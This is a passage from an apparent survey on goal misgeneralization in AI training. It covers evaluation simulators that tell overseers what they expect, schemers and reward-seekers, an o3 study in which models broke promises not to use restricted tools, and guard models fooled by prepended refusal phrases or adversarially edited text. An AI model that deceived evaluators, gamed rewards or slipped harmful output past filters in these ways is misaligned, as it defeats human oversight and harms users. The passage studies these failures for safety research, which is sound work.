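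Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, repeatedly lost points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. It was never rewarded for following as such, but its training included a side task of predicting where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

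The same agent can also fail through a plain loss of capability. When Shah and colleagues turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place. This did little harm to its score, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1. It got large negative scores when it followed the anti-expert, because it could still navigate well.

Shah and colleagues also built a game in which the agent's own success changes the situation. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Its training rewards distinguished the two, since it received points for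 apples and never for shields, but collecting shields had worked well enough. An agent trained on games of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. A harm-prevention system could cause a similar shift by doing its job well, since a home with hardly any falls is unlike the home in which the robot learned.

Goal misgeneralization can occur in language models without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a redundant question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was.

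These experiments establish that correct feedback can produce a wrong goal, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, and they acknowledge this limit. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they change.

### The guarded diamond

The care home's managers could instead ask the robot directly whether anyone has fallen. This helps only if training has taught the robot to report what it has detected, and good training results leave that undetermined too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a story about a vault.

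An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond, because the vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owners to operate. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others produce equally good-looking footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

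Adding cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on an endless contest between the sensors and the security system itself. They start instead from the predictor's ability to predict the footage correctly. If a robber tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in order to predict that footage. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the system to report facts that it has represented but that people cannot see.

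An obvious method is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope it also answers correctly about scenes they cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, predicts what a person would conclude from them, and reports that conclusion. The person's conclusion is correct on every training question, so the two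 reporters give the same answers and have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. But when the vault's system finds a trick that a person would miss, the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training actually prefers the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the translator does not.

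Better training data may still leave the learned goal undetermined. Christiano and colleagues explore this through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where it fails. The builder first suggests that one person should operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts, which would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. Next, the builder proposes that AI assistants should extend human understanding. The breaker replies that ordinary training may discover some facts with much less computation than any process people could follow, so human understanding could still lag behind when both use a similar amount of computation. Finally, the builder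 suggests that people should adopt the best predictive model as their own. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people could not use it to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone will not determine which reporter training produces, and that the training method must also favor the translator where both reporters behave identically. They reach this conclusion because they reject any method that could conceivably fail, however unlikely the failure. They set this standard because they want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people. They say it is not obvious whether training would produce the translator or the human simulator, and they do not claim that it would usually produce the simulator.

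### From a story to a theorem

Friedl and colleagues have since formalized the problem with causal influence diagrams. They call anything that is not latent for a party *observable* to it. Even if a system and its trainers observe the same data, they may not be able to infer the same things from it. For example, a drone may stream its laser scans to its operator, who observes every scan but cannot tell from them the shapes of the objects around the drone, though the drone may be able to infer those shapes very well.

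In this framework, an *agent* is a rule that supplies a policy for every possible distribution shift. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. Suppose a weather-reporting system learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from other measurements. The definition thus covers behavior in situations that training never included.

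Friedl and colleagues also call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Under the paper's technical conditions, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the truth. This gives some reason for hope, because trainers who can check the truth can reward it, and in the situations they check, an agent does best by answering honestly.

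The difficulty comes from situations that training does not cover. Let S be the set of distributions used in training, U the training objective and Ũ some other objective. Training is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The two objectives *substantially diverge* if there is a distribution where every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. The fixed-sensor building more than meets the first definition, because "fewer falls" and "fewer alarms" rank all policies there in the same order, while the definition requires only that they have the same optimal policies. The home with loose mats is a case of substantial divergence.

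The central proof is short:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ on all distributions, inside and outside S.
2. On every distribution in S, its policy is also optimal for U, because the same policies are optimal for both.
3. By the standard of the training objective, the agent is therefore robustly capable throughout training.
4. A training method that might produce any agent of this kind might produce this one.
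5. On the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U.

This result applies to any objectives that training fails to separate, including the robot's two. To apply it to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add an *evaluator*, who compares each answer with her best guess and rewards a match. One objective is "say what is most probably true", and the other is "say what the evaluator will conclude". An agent that pursues the second is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalization of the human simulator. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation, the two objectives are ambiguous in training but diverge in that situation. A training method that is indifferent among robustly capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though all the feedback was correct.

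### Are the residents safe?

The care home's managers would like to ask, "Are the residents safe?" The framework handles only questions about the value of a specific variable, so they would first have to choose a narrower one, such as "Did anyone fall last night?" Suppose they train the robot to answer this in a building with cameras in every room, where a nurse checks each answer against the video and is always right. The robot then goes to a home with no cameras in the bathrooms.

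| Situation | What happened | What the nurse concludes | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training building, fall on camera | A fall | A fall | Yes | Yes |
| Training building, quiet night | No fall | No fall | No | No |
| New home, fall behind a closed bathroom door | A fall | No fall | Yes | No |

In the last row, the robot's microphone has picked up the fall, and both agents can infer what happened. The simulator still answers "No" because the nurse, who has no video, would conclude that. Its answers are wrong in exactly the cases where the managers most need to ask, and nobody will correct them because the nurse agrees with the simulator.

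A less careful nurse would make the situation worse. Friedl and colleagues prove, for almost all environments of a certain kind, that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's judgment differs from its best guess about the truth. Random errors need not have this effect. Suppose the nurse has no video and relies on sensors that miss 10% of falls at random. When the robot sees a fall, the sensors have probably detected it too, so "Yes" is both honest and more likely to earn the reward. Now suppose the sensors still miss 10% of falls, but these are all the falls in one corridor with a dead sensor. The robot can learn that "No" is always the rewarded answer for that corridor, so training teaches it to give false answers about falls there.

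That proof assumes the agent's decision affects nothing except its own score. In a real care home, a "Yes" sends a nurse to the bathroom, so the proof applies only to answers that someone grades but does not act on. The five-step argument doesn't need this assumption, and also covers a robot that moves mats.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a training method may fail to produce an honest agent. It doesn't distinguish a method that fails once in a million runs from one that nearly always fails. Hospitals don't demand certainty from their other equipment, so the managers need to know how likely failure is, and they can't calculate that from the proof.

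The theorem also requires the training method to be "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. The condition therefore describes the developers' ignorance as well as the method. Their abstract omits this condition, and so appears to rule out certainty for every method that gives feedback on behavior alone, but the theorem as proved is narrower. If developers could show that their algorithm always produces the honest agent when two agents score equally, the method would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. No such demonstration is known for neural networks, although learning algorithms do strongly favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The theorem does show that perfect feedback would not by itself make such a demonstration unnecessary.

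*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how feedback on behavior can change the odds that a model learns a particular goal without making it certain. A small language model saw one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s, the suggestibility of a simulated evaluator, varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If s varies evenly over this range, accepting a wrong answer also earns 1 point on average. A model that checks the sums and a model that always agrees with the user would then earn the same average score, so training could not distinguish between them.

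Harris and colleagues added a label to each prompt that stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they set the label to 0%, a level absent from training. The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. The feedback was still based only on behavior, and when the stated suggestibility was high, it favored agreeing with errors. But the result varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, and the other three continued to agree with the user much as the original model had.

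A care home could try something similar by stating in the training prompts which rooms the nurse could see, then telling the robot in use that she could see them all. The main obstacle would be identifying failed training runs. Harris and colleagues could identify their three because they knew the correct sums. If the managers trained nine robots and three became evaluation simulators, all nine might have perfect training records, and the managers would need an independent way to detect falls behind bathroom doors.

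Friedl and colleagues make other simplifying assumptions, some of which make the trainers' task easier. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "fall" means the same to both. This excludes the possibility that worried Christiano and colleagues, that a model might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond". But the theorem also assumes that agents are optimal on every training distribution, and real systems are not. A real robot makes mistakes in training, and those mistakes might reveal something about its goal that a perfect score would not.

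The theorem also does not rule out training that uses a system's internal computation. Two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently. An honest robot would infer its answer from the sound of the fall, whereas an evaluation simulator would also have to work out what the nurse could see. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from *interpretability* methods, which try to read a model's internal computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the diamond story, looks for a way to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault or that someone will tamper with the cameras. Shah and colleagues see promise in selecting models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but warn that training might then yield a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well.

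## What decides which proxy a system learns

When training rewards two goals equally, which one the system learns depends on how easily it learns the features each goal refers to, what it has already learned, and how reliably each goal leads to reward when conditions vary.

A near-tie can be as much of a problem as an exact tie. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the highest average reward can leave a wrong goal in place if the situations that separate it from the right one are rare enough. Suppose the care-home robot trains for 1,000 simulated months while a nurse counts every fall on video. The floor sensors are loose mats in two of those months and fixed in the rest. A robot that always steadies residents loses four points a month. A robot that moves the mats whenever it can also loses four points in each of 998 months, but loses ten in each of the other two, so its average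 loss is 4.012. Ordinary variation in the number of falls could easily hide this 0.3% difference. Rare distinguishing situations are sometimes enough to correct a system, however. In CoinRun, a few distinguishing levels largely corrected the agent, whereas the cheese-maze agent needed far more variety.

### Mazes with colored shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effects of features and training history by training agents to find colored shapes in small mazes. The maze changed every episode, but the goal object, such as a red cross, stayed the same. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. When the object was a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" fit this reward equally well.

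Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 possible goals, which combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then made eight copies of every agent and gave each copy a second stage of training, with a different red or black object as its goal. They left blue out of the second stage because it would have mirrored red. The main analysis covers 108 agents, made up of the 12 originals and 96 copies.

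In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences between goal objects, even though training had never required them to choose between two. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favored object in an average of 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That average comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a *distractor*, a second object that earned no reward.

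Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and interfered with learning the new one. For example, an agent that had already trained on another red object came to value red even more when it trained on red crosses, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained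 on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

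> v = φ · Sw

where φ marks which color and shape the object has. The table S sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects the value of another. The predicted chance that the agent goes to a lone object, rather than reaching nothing, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

For each training stage, the method adjusts w in small steps that make the simulated agent more likely to reach the goal. It also adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by τ, because real agents don't become perfect. Without a distractor, these steps push the goal's value toward 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698 and corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

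A simplified calculation shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, no feature affects another, every value starts at zero, and the target is 1.4.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

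At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.7, which it divides equally between red and cross, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Psychologists have long described a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

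Features differ in strength in the fitted model. If values start at zero, about 67% of the object's value should come from its shape after training on a red cross, but only 44% after training on a red diamond. These predictions agree with the preferences of the two agents described above.

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler predictors. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices.

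| Predictor | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that gives each agent its own value for every color and shape, fitted directly to that agent's choices, has an error of 0.125. Latent policy gradients use 57 parameters for all the agents and close about 89% of the gap between the error from assuming equal chances and that result. They predicted the favored object in 79% of pairs when Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object. In the same comparison, the early stage mattered a great deal, but the fact that it came first mattered much less. Ignoring the order barely increased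 the error, although it made more difference when the model had to predict two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

### Tasks first, safety later

Developers also train language models in stages, and they intend some later stages to shape the model's values. Suppose the robot first learns to keep the alarm log quiet, and its developers then add safety training in which a nurse counts real falls. If the sensors are still fixed, the goal "fewer alarms" already produces almost the right behavior. By the logic of the maze model, safety training would then mostly strengthen that goal and do little to strengthen "fewer falls". Other early goals, such as finishing a round quickly, could persist because the safety exercises never penalize them.

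Brown and Young's equations also suggest that training with a distractor present would weaken an old goal. In the simulations, this training lowers the value of the distractor's features, and lowers it more if the agent is likely to choose the distractor. For the robot, this would mean safety training with loose mats, where a nurse penalizes the robot for falls that the mats miss. Safety training would then have to include the tempting option as well as examples of good conduct.

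The maze experiments support this only as a possibility. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, with one random seed per agent and at most two stages of equal length. Networks of that type were already known to favor shape. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may poorly describe a goal like "keep residents safe". The maze agents started from random parameters, whereas a language model starts safety training with some understanding of injury from the text it was trained on. Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of early values and easily learned features.

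### The behavioral selection model

The maze agents' goals concerned objects they could see. A more capable system might also learn goals that concern the training process itself. Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed the *behavioral selection model* in December 2025 to compare these possibilities. It treats training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, the parts of a system's computation that drive its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces lead training to strengthen it. The model therefore uses a causal graph of an action's consequences, including the consequences for the pattern itself. A simple version for the robot would be:

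> steadying a resident → fewer falls → fewer alarms → higher score → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern controls the robot in use → longer-term effects

The robot could learn to pursue any of these outcomes and behave the same way in the building with fixed sensors. The differences would appear in a home with loose mats, particularly if the managers later changed the scoring. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training constrains a system's motivations even less than it constrains its actions.

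| What the robot learned to pursue | Loose mats, score based on alarms | Managers announce that a nurse will score falls from video |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer falls | Steadies residents | Steadies residents |
| Fewer alarms | Moves the mats | Still moves the mats |
| A higher score | Moves the mats | Steadies residents |
| A mixture of habits | Walks beside residents as it did in training | Does the same |

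The graph also shows why the reliability of a goal matters. If some of the training sensors raise a false alarm whenever a door slams, a robot that pursues fewer falls has no reason to close doors gently, so it loses points that a robot pursuing fewer alarms would keep. If the scoring program also mistakenly counts some alarms twice, a robot that pursues a higher score can gain by avoiding those alarms first. Each imperfect link in the chain gives an advantage to the goals that come after it, provided that the robot can work out what they require.

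### Fitness-seekers, schemers and habits

Mallen later extended the argument in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which describes three families of motivation that could all score about as well as possible in training. *Fitness-seekers* pursue their own selection, or something very close to it in the causal graph, as an end in itself. *Schemers* pursue selection as a means to some later consequence. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior, like the robot with its habits. Training rewards all three about equally, so other tendencies of the training process must determine which one a system learns.

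Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because training reinforces a single, general goal in every situation. But schemers must also reason that being selected serves their later goal. If this extra reasoning never changes what they do in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

A *reward-seeker*, which pursues a high score, is one kind of fitness-seeker. The robot might instead seek the reward from each separate action, ignoring the rest of the episode, or seek to remain the version that the care home uses, even if that meant less reward. This last kind would be hard to identify. If the managers honestly offered the robot control of its own score in an isolated test, a pure reward-seeker would accept, but a robot that sought to stay in use would refuse, because accepting could get it replaced. Managers who retrained every robot that accepted might therefore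 end up with one that was better at going unnoticed.

A similar question is how far ahead a reward-seeker would look. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that a model might seek reward beyond the current episode if it identifies with its parameters, which persist across episodes, rather than with a single run. The evidence includes a model that reasoned about weakening a classifier meant to detect its own kind of misconduct. But researchers had built that model to exploit its rewards, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary training produces.

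Mallen expects real motivations to be mixed, and says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. A small additional motive may matter most when a system concludes it is no longer in training. A robot that mainly pursued its score but also had some learned concern for residents might then look after them better than a pure reward-seeker would. Redwood Research's later post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes its analysis as speculation about the future.

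In 2026 Mallen also acknowledged a large gap in the behavioral selection model. It leaves out the effects of an AI system's reflection on its own motives, and this reflection might be the main influence on them. He compared it with human culture, which accounts for many motives that evolution did not directly select. Systems that share memories or continue learning could change one another's goals after training ends, so even a complete account of selection in training might not predict their eventual goals.

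### Whether reward becomes the goal

People who expect reward-seeking often start from the variety of modern training. A habit that helps in one building may be useless in the next, while working out what the scoring program will count helps in all of them. If the robot does this in a fraction p of its attempts, then

> expected score = p × (average score when it reasons about scoring) + (1 − p) × (average score when it follows habits)

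As long as the first average is higher, training tends to raise p. But training also improves the habits, and if they catch up while p is still tiny, reasoning about the score loses its advantage before it becomes common. Training in many buildings favors such reasoning if it carries over between buildings better than the habits do. The initial frequency of the reasoning also matters, because training can only reinforce reasoning that sometimes occurs.

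In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that this outcome does not follow from the nature of reinforcement learning, and that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves", meaning that it strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent gets reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations for recognizing trash, moving toward it and putting it away. Likewise, if the robot earns points after noticing that a resident is unsteady and offering an arm, the computations behind those actions become stronger. If a concept of "score" played no part in producing the actions, it has no obvious way to become the robot's goal.

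Critics replied that the answer depends on the algorithm. Some agents plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, so reward is their target by design. Many others learn to estimate future reward during training, which at least gives them a representation of it. Some critics also thought few researchers had made the mistake Turner described.

Turner has since clarified that his claim does not cover *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. A system can learn such tricks without pursuing reward itself. Mallen makes the same distinction. A model with a collection of learned tricks is less likely to invent a new strategy than one that coherently seeks reward.

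Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. His original argument assumed that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become the main goal, but language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a finished task and tampers with the signal to raise it. The two sides could agree that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it and still disagree about how often those computations concern reward and how much they improve the score.

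### Two experiments on language models

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on whether reasoning matters separately from outcomes. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included an incorrect test case, and an instruction encouraging it to cheat to pass the tests. They kept only the honest solutions, so that every training example had the desired outcome, and trained models on them without the instruction. According to Azarbal, one of the researchers, training on perfectly labeled outcomes can still make a model more likely to cheat.

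A likely explanation is that training on the honest solutions also reinforced thoughts about cheating. About half of the reasoning in the examples mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The effect depended on how often the model cheated before training. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Even so, all the models cheated more after this training than after standard training.

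Turner counted the result as a success for his view. One reader objected that it shows only that training reinforces the reasoning a model writes out. Turner's theory concerns internal computations, and training could make the same text more likely through a different computation from the one that first produced it. The experiment also trained models by having them imitate selected examples rather than by trial and reward. Another reader suggested training on the answers alone to help show whether the written reasoning caused the effect.

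Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, test reward-seeking more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs change about the grader, the process that scores its output.

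To change those beliefs, they trained two versions of each copy on invented articles and textbooks. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both versions programming tasks that the model could not finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use that tool.

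A copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. In similar tests where the grader and the user preferred different programming styles, such as different kinds of loop, later copies also sided with the grader more often. Responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests that the late copies had not simply absorbed the documents more thoroughly.

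The researchers also tried the method on models whose dispositions they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to favor the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the favored authority in all three. On one feature of programming style, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 86 points for a separate version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards.

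These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to what its grader rewards. They do not refute Turner's narrower prediction, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without valuing the reward signal itself or trying to interfere with it. The o3 results also come from a single training run. By design, the measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. The second model would have no reason to keep seeking approval once the grader could no longer modify it.

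## How harm filters and refusal training fail on unfamiliar inputs

Language model developers use filters, such as guard models, and *refusal training* to prevent harmful text. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline requests that its developers consider harmful. Both methods train models on labeled examples, so the models can learn shortcuts that may go unnoticed until somebody tests the system on text from a different source.

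### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research to build a filter that would almost never fail. The task was to continue a story without injuring a character. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model tried again. Good average performance was not enough, because the task stood in for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

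Contractors labeled each *snippet* (the three sentences plus the continuation) as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure". The team treated "Unsure" as injurious in training to make the classifier cautious. They trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets, about 10% of them injurious.

The team then used *adversarial training*, in which people or programs search for inputs that a system gets wrong and developers add them to its training data. In the first of three rounds, contractors manually wrote injurious snippets that the classifier rated as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets to produce many more. In the last round, contractors used an editing tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested alternatives.

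Adversarial training made misses harder to find. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find one in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The misses also became milder, according to one researcher who rated ten from each classifier without knowing their source. In the worst of the ten from the first classifier, a character was revealed to have lost his only hand, while the worst from the last only implied that someone's father had already died.

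Performance on ordinary snippets, however, did not measurably improve. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a test set of 100,033. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even this large test could not have detected a modest improvement.

The miss rate was low largely because the threshold was strict. The final system discarded any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could always generate another sentence. Most harm-prevention systems can't be so cautious. If a care-home robot refused a quarter of harmless requests for help standing up, residents would get up without help.

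### Why the team retracted its optimism

Redwood Research later said its first announcement of these results had been too positive, and that it regretted the misleading impression. The team had wanted a classifier with no injurious failures that anyone could find, but they still saw failures in randomly chosen text. Blatant failures also remained. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a passage in which a character plainly dies of a gruesome injury. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough for the passage to get through.

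A further check suggested that the classifier had learned little from the adversarial examples. When the team set the threshold at 50% instead of the usual fraction of a percent, the classifier rated over 99% of the tool-made snippets in a validation set as safe, although most of them were injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from features that marked text as attack data. About 62% of the tool-made training snippets were injurious, compared with 10% of the original ones, so signs that a contractor had rewritten a snippet helped predict its label. A classifier that gave such text a slightly higher score would catch more attacks at a very low threshold without getting better at recognizing injuries elsewhere.

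The way the team collected the examples also limited what the classifier could learn from them. The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. As a result, the classifier saw few of the blatant injuries that it later missed. The team also updated the classifier only once during the final attack, which let contractors reuse the same tactics. More frequent updates might have forced them to look for new weaknesses.

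Many of the misses were capability failures. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and if it failed to recognize that a scene involved an injury, it could let the scene through regardless of what it had been trained to look for. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little from that about how to give a capable system the right goal. The team therefore proposed studying tasks in which only a competent system can cause a catastrophe. For example, researchers could count only vividly described injuries and train the story generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would rarely write such a description by accident, and a generator skilled enough to write one should be able to learn not to.

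Several of the team's own choices could explain the poor result, and the team thought adversarial training might succeed in a better-run project on an easier task.

### Words that stand in for harm

Many guard models now have several billion parameters and follow a story much better than the injury classifier did, but they still learn shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards often rely too heavily on particular words that accompany the harmful label in training, and that their performance drops considerably when those words occur in a different pattern. Tasawong and colleagues say that discouraging the shortcut is not enough, because training must also promote the features that the developers intended. Otherwise, a guard that can no longer rely on the word "kill" might come to rely on another word.

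Some guards check an assistant's responses as well as users' requests, and these guards can learn to treat a polite refusal as a sign of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and none of these refusals is labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers often get the harmless responses in such datasets from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful responses from models without it.

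The labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal harms nobody. But the dataset has no response that contains a refusal and gives harmful help, so the presence of a refusal predicts the harmless label perfectly, just as the end wall in CoinRun predicted the coin's location.

To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal phrase to the start of harmful responses and left the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such phrases and three control sentences with no refusal. For each set of three, the table gives the share of harmful responses for which at least one addition changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

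| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B detected only 67.38% of the harmful responses without the refusal phrases, and adding them reduced its detections by more than half. GR-Train has nearly the same imbalance as WildGuardMix, with a harmful label on 114 of its 19,750 refusals. Aegis2 includes 5,200 artificial safe responses that, besides refusing directly, explain the danger, suggest an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere, so its harmless responses do not all sound alike.

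The pattern is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, but these guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Training the same model on each dataset would test this better. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data, also showed the shortcut, generally more strongly in the smaller model of each family.

Mistaking the altered responses for refusals explains some of the guards' errors, but not all. Some guards also label each response as a refusal or compliance. When GuardReasoner-1B wrongly changed its harm label, it also changed its refusal label from "compliance" to "refusal" in 65.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the larger Qwen3Guard.

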